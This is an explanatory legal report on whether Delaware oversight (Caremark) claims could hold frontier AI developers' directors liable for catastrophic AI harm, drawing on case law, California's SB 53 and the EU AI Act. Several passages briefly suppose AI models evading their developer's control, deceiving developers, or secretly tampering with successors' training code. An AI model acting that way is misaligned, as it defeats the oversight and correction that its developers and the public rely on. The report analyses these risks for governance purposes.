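# Could Catastrophic AI Risk Make Company Directors Liable for Failed Oversight?

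## What is an oversight claim, and what would one over AI have to prove?

In American corporate law, an oversight claim is an allegation that a company's directors failed, in bad faith, to monitor the company. Lawyers also call it a Caremark claim, after the 1996 Delaware case that set out the modern form of directors' duty to monitor. Delaware's law matters well beyond the state because many large American companies incorporate there, and courts in other states generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes over directors' duties.

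Stockholders have brought oversight claims over contaminated ice cream, aircraft safety, opioid sales and sexual harassment. Whether such a claim could succeed over a catastrophe caused by an AI system is an open question. The question matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies have published accounts of how their models might contribute to mass casualties, so their directors have had some notice of the danger.

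### Whose duty it is, and whose suit

Stockholders elect a company's directors, who together form its board. Under Delaware's corporation statute, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice, directors appoint the chief executive, approve mergers and other major decisions, and leave nearly everything else to officers and employees. Directors owe the company two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in the honest belief that they are serving the company's interests. They do not owe these duties to customers, neighbors or the public.

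Directors owe their duties to the company, so the company has the right to sue directors who breach them. The board normally decides whether the company goes to court, and few boards would sue their own members. Delaware law therefore lets a stockholder sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. Any money recovered goes to the company. People the company has injured must bring their own claims under tort law, usually against the company itself.

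A listeria outbreak in early 2015 at Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, shows the division. Three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its stockholders. Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, called those financial losses less consequential than the deaths but "nonetheless important for this litigation". The stockholder was suing on the company's behalf, so a judgment in his favor would have paid the victims' families nothing.

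### Three cases and two forms of claim

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" against employees. Chancellor Allen (1996) read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to settle charges and claims over its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Allen thought the case against its directors was extremely weak and approved a settlement of modest compliance reforms. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure an adequate information and reporting system exists.

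Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter*, an opinion by Justice Holland (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, chiefly because its employees had failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the board had a compliance program that reported to it regularly, and the plaintiffs conceded that no warnings had reached the directors.

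In the 2019 Blue Bell case, by contrast, the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. The complaint alleged that the board of a company with a single product had no committee on food safety, no regular process for discussing it and no protocol for passing safety reports up to directors. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) described the ruling as about "mission critical" issues, meaning risks so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor them.

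Since *Stone*, Delaware courts have recognized two forms of the claim. The first is a reporting-system failure, in which the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system that would inform them of major risks. A frontier AI developer's board would fit this description if it never arranged to hear the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The second is a case of ignored red flags, in which the directors had a system but consciously disregarded clear warnings, such as repeated reports of a model evading its controls that the board read and deliberately did nothing about.

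In Blue Bell, the Supreme Court also looked at whether safety information reached the board. According to the complaint, managers had received warnings about food safety during a crucial period, and directors had heard nothing of substance. The lower court had dismissed the claim because it thought the stockholder was really complaining that the company monitored badly, not that it failed to monitor. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, a large and competent AI safety team would not by itself protect directors who had no regular way of learning what the team had found.

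### Bad faith, and why exculpation does not cover it

Both forms require bad faith. Holland wrote that the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not discharging their obligations, and that the AmSouth plaintiffs were seeking "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith". Following an earlier 2006 ruling about the Walt Disney Company, he gave three examples of bad faith: acting for some purpose other than the company's interest, intending to break the law, and intentionally failing to act in the face of a known duty. Oversight claims usually rest on the last of these. Carelessness is not enough, even if it amounts to gross negligence. A board that sets up a mediocre system, misreads a safety evaluation or trusts the wrong expert has not acted in bad faith if it was honestly trying.

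Allen had defended the high bar on practical grounds. Capable people would be less willing to join boards if a court could later hold them liable for inattention, and directors who feared personal liability for bad decisions would avoid risks that diversified investors want companies to take. The same reasoning supports the business judgment rule, which keeps courts from second-guessing directors by presuming that they decide in good faith and on adequate information. The argument from diversification is weaker for an AI catastrophe than for a failed product, because an investor with money in many companies can absorb the collapse of one but has little protection against an event that damages all of them at once.

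If a company's charter has an exculpation provision, a stockholder who wants damages from its directors for poor oversight has to prove bad faith, because negligence is not enough. Delaware lets these provisions free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Allen had discussed oversight as a matter of care, and Caremark's directors argued that their company's charter would have been enough to defeat the suit. *Stone* removed that defense by classifying a bad-faith failure of oversight as a breach of the duty of loyalty.

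### Why most claims end at the pleading stage

Judges dismiss most oversight claims at the complaint stage, long before trial. The claim belongs to the company and the board manages the company, so a stockholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. To show futility under the test applied in *Stone*, the stockholder must allege specific facts that create a reasonable doubt that the board could decide impartially whether to sue. One way is to show that the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability, which in an oversight case requires a strong showing of bad faith at the outset. Another is to show that directors are too close to the people they would have to sue. In the Blue Bell case, the plaintiff's claim against two executives required eight directors who could not decide impartially. The lower court found only seven, but the Supreme Court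 added a former finance chief who owed his whole career to the chief executive's family. Plaintiffs usually take their facts from company records, which stockholders have a limited right to inspect. The records can also defeat a claim by showing that the board did exercise oversight. The AmSouth complaint drew on a consultant's report that described annual presentations to the board and quarterly reviews by one of its committees.

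A large loss to the company does not make up for missing facts about the directors. ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks* gives the example of Centene, a health insurer that paid over $500 million to settle claims about inaccurate data. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in 2024, partly because the plaintiff had only inferred that a committee told the rest of the board what it knew.

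Oversight claims now survive motions to dismiss more often than they once did. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) credits the 2019 Blue Bell ruling with making this easier. The Delaware Court of Chancery recently let a claim proceed alleging that directors and officers of the real-estate company eXp World Holdings failed to respond to clear signs of sexual misconduct (Akin, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, 2026). But the same court dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors in August 2026, and Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, concluded that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after events that make headlines.

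Trials are rarer still. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, dates "perhaps the first" trial of an oversight claim involving a public company director to July 2025, when an $8 billion claim by Meta's stockholders reached court. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) treats the Blue Bell trial, which ended in late March 2026, as the first. Either way, the first trial came nearly three decades after Allen's opinion. Bloomberg Law thought the Blue Bell directors would very probably win, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows". The court does not appear to have issued a decision in that case by early December 2026.

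### No Delaware ruling on AI so far

In May 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), of the law firm WilmerHale, reported in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had adjudicated an oversight claim over AI risk. In Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, attorneys at the law firm Akerman likewise found no final decision on failures of AI governance. No court appears to have issued one by early December 2026, though AI-related suits are pending. Predictions about how an AI oversight claim would fare therefore rely on oversight cases about ice cream, banking and aircraft.

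In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Pierluigi Matera predicts that the bad-faith standard will stay the same but the evidence will change. Many companies now use AI to screen transactions, complaints and security logs, so a model may determine which warnings reach directors. "A board cannot consciously disregard a warning that never materializes," Matera writes. Directors could still be at fault if they kept relying on monitoring software after learning that it was missing things. They might learn this, for instance, because alerts had dropped off while complaints from outside kept arriving.

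That analysis is mainly about companies that use AI to monitor some other business. For a frontier developer, the AI is the product and the source of the danger, and it may also be part of the monitoring system. Harvard's Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* comes closer to this situation. It argues that oversight claims over AI harm could succeed, and it puts companies whose core business is AI first among the likely settings. A claim would still have to show the sustained or systematic failure that Allen required, and the paper has no AI case to support its argument.

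### Three scales of harm and six hurdles

Catastrophic AI risk covers events of very different sizes, and an oversight claim that works at one size may fail at another. This report therefore uses three working definitions, which are not legal terms. A serious incident causes some deaths, or losses that a large company can absorb. The Blue Bell outbreak and the Caremark settlements were roughly this size. A survivable catastrophe kills many people or does many billions of dollars of damage, as a cyberattack on a national power grid might. It threatens the company's existence, but courts and insurers continue to function. A civilization-scale event, such as an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, does so much harm that courts or companies may no longer function. The two larger kinds are tail risks, which are very unlikely but would do very great harm.

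Whatever the scale, a plaintiff would have to clear six hurdles, in this order:

1. Breach. The board had no system for learning about the risk, or clear warnings reached it and it did not respond.
2. Bad faith. The directors knew that they were neglecting their duty.
3. Corporate loss. The company itself lost money, through fines, damages, lost sales or the like. Harm to outsiders counts only so far as it comes back to the company as a cost.
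4. Causation. The directors' failure led to the loss. Allen noted that nobody could assume that an adequate information system would prevent every loss, though he left open whether plaintiffs must prove this link or directors must disprove it. AI may make the point harder to settle either way, since it is often difficult, as Bongiorno and colleagues observe, to tell why a model behaves as it does.
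5. An eligible plaintiff. Someone with the right to enforce the company's claim has to come forward. That is normally a stockholder, but a failed company's claim can pass to others: Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2025), in *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*, describe a suit that a bankruptcy plan administrator brought directly.
6. Collectable money. The directors or their insurers can pay. ACC Docket warns that companies usually cannot reimburse directors for this kind of liability and that insurance policies have gaps. Directors with too few assets to pay what a court orders are, in lawyers' language, judgment-proof.

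A larger event makes some of these hurdles easier to clear and others harder. After a serious incident, the plaintiff may have to argue over whether the company suffered much loss at all. After a survivable catastrophe, the loss would be clear, but it could be many times the directors' combined wealth and insurance. After a civilization-scale event, there might be no court to hear the case and no company to receive the money, even if the directors had plainly acted in bad faith.

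## Must a law be broken, and is catastrophic AI risk mission-critical?

In practice, a claim that a board breached its oversight duty depends on whether positive law was at stake (a binding statute or regulation, not a voluntary standard or prudent practice) and whether the risk was central to the company's business. Judges consider both questions, although neither appears in *Stone*'s two-part test. The question about law is the harder one for a frontier developer, because few laws govern how anyone builds or releases an AI model.

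*Splitting Caremark's Atom*, an August 2026 working paper by Bubb and Cohen, reports that every reporting-system claim to survive a motion to dismiss involved legal compliance. It found no decision sustaining such a claim over business risk, the risk of loss from lawful activity, which directors may choose to run. Judges also come close to requiring a legal problem in red-flag cases. Whether a risk is central to the business matters mainly when the complaint is that the board had no reporting system. Directors may not ignore warnings of illegality that reach them, however small the part of the business concerned.

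### From Citigroup to SolarWinds

Allen did not distinguish legal risk from business risk. In 1996 he wrote that a board's information system should cover the company's business performance as well as its compliance with law. The distinction dates from a 2009 Delaware opinion in a suit by Citigroup's stockholders, who accused its directors of failing to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. Chancellor Chandler called their theory "a bit of a twist" on the usual oversight claim. He thought the stockholders, despite citing red flags, wanted to hold directors liable for business decisions that had turned out badly. He also worried about hindsight bias, since judges, like other people, tend to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

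Bubb and Cohen think Chandler could have dismissed the Citigroup case without distinguishing business risk from illegal conduct. Citigroup had a board-level system for monitoring risk, and the alleged warnings were about the mortgage market in general, not the bank's own position. They also doubt that concern about hindsight bias explains the distinction, since judges are prone to the same bias when they review a compliance program after a scandal. A court can examine whether a board equipped itself to understand a risk without judging whether the board was right to take it. Chandler left open that some claim over business risk might succeed, but none has.

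Ten years later, the distinction helped a plaintiff in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019). Clovis was a young drug company with a flagship cancer treatment. Reynolds (2019) recounts its stockholders' allegations that the directors ignored reports that the drug was unlikely to pass regulatory tests, and that the company lost $1 billion in value when the market found out. A disappointing drug is an ordinary business risk, but federal rules governed how Clovis could test the drug and bring it to market. Vice Chancellor Slights distinguished overseeing business risk from overseeing compliance with such rules, and he let the claim go ahead. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019), in *In re Clovis*, quote his conclusion that the oversight duty "must be more rigorously exercised" where outside regulation governs a company's mission-critical operations.

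The nearest precedent for AI is a case about SolarWinds, which sold software for managing computer networks. The software needed access to customers' systems to work. According to the complaint, Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, exposing as many as 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. SolarWinds's stock lost almost 40 percent of its value. The company had been using the password "solarwinds123" for at least two years. In the 26 months between its stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity, and one of its committees had a single briefing on it.

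In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim. He called cybersecurity "mission critical" for online service providers, but the stockholders had not identified a law that the company broke. They cited guidance on cybersecurity disclosures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of public companies, and a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock ruled that neither was positive law on how a company must protect its systems. He also found that SolarWinds had at least a minimal reporting system, and that nobody had told the directors about the password. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for his reasons in a short order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Mike Bingle* (2023).

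Glasscock was also unsure whether a crime by outsiders could ever be connected closely enough to the board to make directors liable, though he did not need to resolve the question. The alleged failures at Blue Bell and Boeing concerned the companies' own compliance with safety rules, whereas SolarWinds was the victim of somebody else's crime. An AI catastrophe could resemble either kind of case. If terrorists used a model to design a pathogen, the developer could blame the terrorists, though unlike SolarWinds it would have supplied the tool. The developer could not blame outside criminals if the model escaped its control and did the damage itself.

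The most recent decision to restate the line between business and legal risk is *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), which favored Boeing's directors in August. Zurn quoted an earlier opinion: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." The board knew that the company had an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic and was receiving defective parts from a supplier. Zurn treated reports of such problems as reports of business risk, even though two of the company's aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. A report to a frontier developer's board that its safety team was understaffed or that testing was behind schedule would probably be treated the same way, unless a rule required the staff or the tests.

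### Would a catastrophe be the "extreme hypothetical"?

Glasscock wrote that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, but that he could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to such liability. Zurn repeated the remark in a footnote in 2026, so it still carries some weight, although neither judge said what the hypothetical might involve.

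If a company broke no law, the scale of an AI catastrophe would probably not be enough to make its directors liable. Glasscock was imagining extreme bad faith by directors, and he complained of plaintiffs who "find a corporate trauma" and then allege that the board failed to prevent it. Ten thousand deaths would make a claim more sympathetic, but they would not be evidence of what the directors knew.

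The case for liability would be stronger if a company's own scientists warned the board that a model could help kill large numbers of people, and the board ordered them to stop testing so that it would receive no more warnings. The directors would find it hard to call that a judgment about how much risk to run, since they would have deliberately avoided the information they needed to make one. They would still reply that no law required the tests and that releasing the model was legal. Existing cases would favor the directors, though no court has had to apply those cases to facts like these.

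The plaintiff could also rely on a question the Boeing opinion left open, which is whether a red flag must indicate a legal violation. Zurn quoted one earlier decision under which a red flag may show that the company was violating the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and another under which the ignored risks must be obvious legal violations. A lawful but plainly disastrous course of conduct could be enough under the first wording. Zurn did not have to choose between the two because she found that the warnings to Boeing's board met neither.

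In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Should Caremark Encompass?*, the law professor Claire Hill proposes extending the oversight duty to any risk of harm to third parties that would significantly damage the company, whether or not the conduct is illegal. She notes that the most successful oversight claims have involved visible harm to outsiders, such as plane crashes and tainted food, and that the damage to the company's reputation and finances was arguably as bad as its legal trouble. An AI catastrophe would easily fit her proposal. But Hill expects most of the change to come through what judges say directors ought to do, and much less through judgments against them, so even under her version a plaintiff might recover no money.

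### Why Delaware asks both questions

Oddly, a board can escape liability for ignoring a lawful danger that could destroy the company, and also for failing to monitor compliance with a law that matters little to its business. Bubb and Cohen's explanation is that Delaware's courts pursue two purposes through a single test. One is to protect stockholders from inattentive managers, which would justify a duty to monitor any large risk, lawful or not. The other is to make companies obey the law, which would justify a duty to monitor compliance with any law, whether or not it is important to profits. Under the single test, each purpose limits the other, and claims succeed almost entirely where both apply.

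Plaintiffs must show illegality because they must show bad faith. A plaintiff who accuses directors of disregarding a known duty has to identify that duty. Directors have a duty not to let the company break the law, because they have no authority to allow it, even at a profit. They have no comparable duty to avoid lawful business risks, since deciding which of those to take is the board's job.

Courts care whether a risk is central to the company's business for a different reason. Judges are uncomfortable letting stockholders enforce public law for the benefit of strangers, especially when any money recovered goes to the company, so they describe the case as one about the company's welfare. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Laster called employees' safety mission-critical partly because employees do the work that affects the company's value.

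Laster also explained that showing a risk is central is a way to prove bad faith, but is not strictly required. If a board makes no effort to monitor a central compliance risk, a court may infer that the neglect was deliberate. For a peripheral risk, the plaintiff needs separate evidence of what the directors were thinking, and there is little of it when the board never discussed the subject. The inference extends to "central compliance risks", a somewhat wider category than mission-critical ones.

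Bubb and Cohen illustrate the resulting gap with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. The bank had no chief risk officer for eight months while it was heavily exposed to interest rates. Its bets on long-term bonds were lawful, so a Delaware oversight claim would have faced the same obstacle that defeated Citigroup's stockholders. But federal banking law lets the government's deposit insurer sue for gross negligence, and in October 2025 a federal judge allowed the insurer's claims to proceed. No similar federal statute exists for AI developers.

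Their remedy is to replace the single duty with two:

| | Duty to protect stockholders | Duty to obey the law |
|---|---|---|
| What the board must monitor | Business performance and significant operational risks, lawful or not | Compliance with laws that forbid conduct, central to the business or not |
| Fault that breaches it | Gross negligence | Gross negligence for inattention; bad faith for consciously helping the company break the law |
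| Can the charter free directors from damages? | Yes, unless they acted in bad faith | No |

The proposal would considerably change the position of a frontier developer's directors. A board that was grossly negligent about a lawful catastrophic risk would be in breach, though an exculpation provision would usually protect the directors from paying damages. If the gross negligence concerned compliance with a safety statute, they could owe damages without proof that they knew they were failing. No court has adopted the proposal, and its treatment of gross negligence depends on classifying obedience to law as a matter of loyalty, which Bubb and Cohen call plausible but not settled.

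### Three ways a risk becomes mission-critical

Delaware's courts have never listed what makes a risk mission-critical. In *When Does Caremark Have Teeth?*, Arlen concludes from the cases that judges looked for a legal violation that could do lasting damage to the company, usually by cutting its future revenue, and that deaths did not decide the question. Arlen writes that such damage can happen when customers desert the company, regulators shut it out of a market, or it loses a vital means of production. A company that sells little except access to frontier models could suffer all three.

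Customer flight is the most likely route to mission-critical status. Arlen's version requires a violation that harms consumers so badly that many would stop buying the product once they heard of it, and the product must account for a large share of sales. It does not matter whether news of the harm would have driven them away without a violation. This test is harder to apply to AI because the victims may not be customers. A bank that uses a model to draft letters might keep using it after a terrorist somewhere else had used it to plan an attack. The bank would have more reason to leave if the model had deceived its own developer, since it would be relying on the same model. Loss of control therefore fits this route better than misuse.

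In many of the claims that survived dismissal, regulators had the power to keep the company's product off the market. The government could ground Boeing's planes, and it could refuse to let Clovis sell its drug. American law has no general system for licensing AI models, so no federal agency has an equivalent routine power over a frontier developer. In the EU, however, the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For a company with one family of models and many European customers, such a demand could have nearly the same effect as grounding Boeing's planes.

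Arlen's example of a lost means of production is an oil pipeline destroyed by safety violations. A frontier developer's nearest equivalent is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a thief copied them, the company would still have its own copy but would lose exclusive control of the product. Sabotage could do more damage, because the company might have to discard years of work if a model had secretly tampered with the code and data used to train its successors.

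Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes the safety and controllability of AI systems that modify how they improve themselves as plausibly mission-critical. It also cautions that the Blue Bell ruling arose from an immediate danger to people's health in an industry that was already regulated. Even so, a developer whose only product is frontier AI would struggle to argue that a catastrophe caused by that product was a side issue. A company with other large businesses would have more room to make that argument. But the SolarWinds stockholders' claim failed even though the risk was mission-critical, because they could not point to a broken law.

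### Laws a frontier developer could break

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the most useful American statute for a plaintiff. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of the following:

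- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the Act also covers unreleased models.

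Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A critical safety incident need not have hurt anyone. Stanford Law School points out that the term covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

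SB 53 mainly requires a developer to state what it will do about catastrophic risk and then do it. It does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model or set a level of safety that a model must reach. For an oversight claim, it is still an important change from the SolarWinds case, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework now also breaks the law. Previously, that framework would not have been binding, just as the stock exchange's guide in SolarWinds was not, and the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, still is not.

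New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. After amendments agreed with the legislature, it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.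 The leading oversight cases have concerned American rules, but a Delaware court would have no obvious reason to excuse directors for ignoring binding European law.

A vague legal duty may help a plaintiff less than a specific one. Bubb and Cohen observe that banks have a general legal duty to operate safely and soundly, and that treating every reckless loan as a breach of that duty would erase the difference between legal risk and business risk. A directors' lawyer could make the same argument about a duty to "mitigate" systemic risk. A failure to carry out a required evaluation or report an incident would be much harder to excuse.

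Ordinary law against deception could also support an oversight claim, even without an AI statute. Arlen argues that companies with risky products often mislead business and government customers about the danger, and that directors could be liable for failing to oversee whether those statements were true. The deception would have to conceal something so serious that its discovery would make customers leave in ruinous numbers or regulators step in. This could apply to a developer that falsely told hospitals and banks it had tested a model for dangerous behavior. Arlen developed the theory with SolarWinds in mind, where the underlying security failure was lawful.

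Negligence law is a less promising way to establish illegality, even though it may create the largest liabilities. A developer could owe victims billions of dollars without having violated any statute. Bubb and Cohen treat such compensation as a price a company may decide to pay, not a penalty for forbidden conduct. On their view, a jury's finding that the developer was careless would not show that its directors had neglected positive law.

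Federal law can also pre-empt, or displace, state statutes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, but an act of Congress or a successful constitutional challenge could remove SB 53's duties. A plaintiff relying on SB 53 would then be in the same position as SolarWinds's stockholders, unless the company had also broken a European rule or deceived its customers.

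### The same disaster with and without a breach

Suppose a Delaware company's only business is selling access to one family of frontier models. A small group uses the newest model to help make a pathogen that kills 300 people. Most of the company's customers leave, and it loses billions of dollars. Managers had skipped the tests for biological misuse to meet the model's launch date. The board had never arranged to hear about those tests, and no director had asked about them.

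Whether the directors face a serious claim could depend on the wording of the company's published framework. If it promised those tests before every release, skipping them violated SB 53. The complaint would then resemble the one against Blue Bell's directors. Both would involve a company with a single product, a legal duty about its safety and a board with no way to learn whether anyone was complying. A court could infer bad faith from the lack of a monitoring system. Glasscock's doubt about crimes by outsiders would also carry less weight, because the company itself skipped the tests.

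Now suppose that the framework covered everything SB 53 requires but left the choice of tests to management. The deaths, the losses and the directors' inattention are the same, but the company has not broken the Act. The plaintiff has to argue that this case is the extreme hypothetical, and will probably lose. A board may therefore be safer with a framework that commits the company to little. SB 53 limits this by requiring frameworks to address particular subjects, including the thresholds a company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but it still allows them to be quite vague.

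The breach also has to be related to the disaster. If the company kept every promise in its framework and then reported the deaths a week late, it would have violated SB 53 in a way that had nothing to do with the pathogen. Zurn rejected several of the alleged red flags at Boeing for this reason. The board had heard about debris left inside aircraft and poor control of tools, but the panel blew out of a plane in January 2024 because workers had not replaced four bolts.

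SB 53's $1 million fine matters because it marks the conduct as forbidden. The amount is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, and nobody would bring a derivative suit to recover it. Bubb and Cohen distinguish a price, such as a tax on each ton of pollution, from a sanction, such as a fine for running a red light. A polluter may pay the tax and carry on, but a driver is supposed to stop, whatever the fine. They argue that a modest penalty attached to a flat prohibition is still a sanction. SB 53's fine is a sanction in this sense, so developers may not choose to ignore their frameworks and pay it.

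The size of the fine does not limit the directors' liability. For example, a board might learn that the promised tests would delay a release and cost $50 million in sales, compare this with the $1 million penalty for skipping them, and tell management to skip them. Even if that made financial sense, it would be bad faith under Delaware law because the board chose to break the law for profit. If the untested model then caused a disaster, the company could try to recover from the directors the losses that followed from their decision, which might be thousands of times larger than the fine.

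## Is frontier AI mission-critical at a company with many businesses?

Blue Bell made only ice cream, and Clovis depended on one drug. Several of the largest AI developers, by contrast, make most of their money from other businesses. Alphabet and Meta rely mainly on advertising, Microsoft on software and cloud computing, and Amazon on retail and cloud computing. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI in early 2026, also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. If a model made by one of these companies caused a catastrophe, the directors could argue that AI was one of dozens of risks the company faced.

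That argument matters most if the board had no system for monitoring the risk. Courts infer bad faith from the lack of a system only when the neglected legal risk is central to the company. For other risks, Bubb and Cohen explain, judges presume that a good-faith decision about monitoring is valid, even if the board decides to spend nothing. They see a perverse incentive in this, because setting up reporting on a peripheral risk may bring the board warnings it cannot lawfully ignore, whereas a plaintiff usually has no evidence if the board set up none. Directors of a diversified company can therefore gain from treating AI as peripheral.

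The Delaware decisions below would not bind courts in Washington State, where Microsoft is incorporated, or in Texas, where SpaceX is, though judges there could treat them as guidance.

### Four measures, two companies

A court could measure the importance of frontier AI by its share of revenue, its share of capital spending, how much other products depend on it, or how much a failure could cost. The results Alphabet and Meta filed in early 2026 show how much the choice of measure matters.

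| | Alphabet, 2025 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $403 billion | $201 billion |
| Share from advertising | about 73% | about 98% |
| Capital spending | $91 billion (23% of revenue) | $72 billion (36% of revenue) |
| Net income | $132 billion | $60 billion |

Revenue figures support the directors' argument that frontier AI is not mission-critical. Neither Alphabet nor Meta reports sales of frontier models separately. The closest figure at Alphabet is for Google Cloud, which brought in about 15 percent of revenue, but much of that came from ordinary computing, storage and office software. At Meta, AI barely appears as a source of sales, although it helps choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

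Capital spending, by contrast, suggests that AI is mission-critical. Alphabet and Meta spend most of it on servers and data centers. When they reported their 2025 results, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026 and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion, far more than either spent in 2025. Some of this equipment runs search, advertising and cloud customers' own software, so the totals overstate the AI share. Still, directors who approve budgets of this size would have trouble claiming that they hadn't noticed AI. They might have considered it only as an investment, though, since a board can discuss chips and data centers at every meeting without hearing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

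Dependence is harder to measure. Google has built its Gemini models into search, office software and phones, so a serious defect could affect all of them. But Google ran a very profitable search engine for two decades without Gemini and could presumably do so again for a while. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models developed by OpenAI and Anthropic, so their businesses may depend on a frontier model even when another company has the developer's legal duties.

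Judged by the possible loss, whether frontier AI is mission-critical depends on whether a court counts dollars or asks if the company would survive. A $50 billion bill would ruin most companies, but Alphabet's 2025 profit would have covered it more than twice. A diversified company can therefore have more to lose than a smaller one and still be less likely to fail. If the test is lasting harm to the company, as Arlen argues, even an enormous bill might not make frontier AI mission-critical. Some legal penalties, however, grow with the size of the whole company. If the European Commission applied the AI Act's 3 percent ceiling to Alphabet's entire 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, mostly because of advertising revenue.

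### One plant in Alabama

Delaware judges have let oversight claims proceed when they concerned only a small part of a large company. The clearest example involves AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor now called Cencora. The trouble arose in a pharmacy subsidiary several levels below the parent, according to Potter Anderson's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*. The subsidiary's only business was moving cancer drugs from their original vials into syringes. Manufacturers put slightly more in a vial than its label states, and stockholders alleged that the pharmacy pooled the excess to fill extra syringes, in unclean conditions and without registering with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

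The pharmacy operated from one plant in Dothan, Alabama, from 2001 to 2014. AmerisourceBergen's revenue in 2014 was about $120 billion. The group later paid a $260 million criminal penalty and $625 million to settle civil claims, according to the Cencora Special Litigation Committee's *Appellee Special Litigation Committee’s Corrected Answering Brief* (2024). Together, those payments were less than 1 percent of its 2014 revenue.

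In August 2020 Vice Chancellor Glasscock refused to dismiss the claim. He thought the board probably had no effective reporting system for the pharmacy, but he relied mostly on red flags the board had ignored. A former chief operating officer of the specialty-drugs division had sued over its practices, and federal prosecutors had served a subpoena. According to National Law Review's *Chancery Court Sustains Derivative Action Alleging Caremark Claims*, Glasscock reasoned that directors have enhanced duties over mission-critical products in a heavily regulated industry. The pharmacy fell within that category despite its small size.

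A plaintiff suing Alphabet could cite the AmerisourceBergen case, but the comparison is imperfect. AmerisourceBergen's whole business was distributing drugs, so the pharmacy broke the kind of rule on which the entire company depended. Laws on catastrophic AI risk have no such connection to Alphabet's advertising business. Similarly, launch licensing is plainly central to SpaceX because of its rockets, but that does not make AI law central to the company too.

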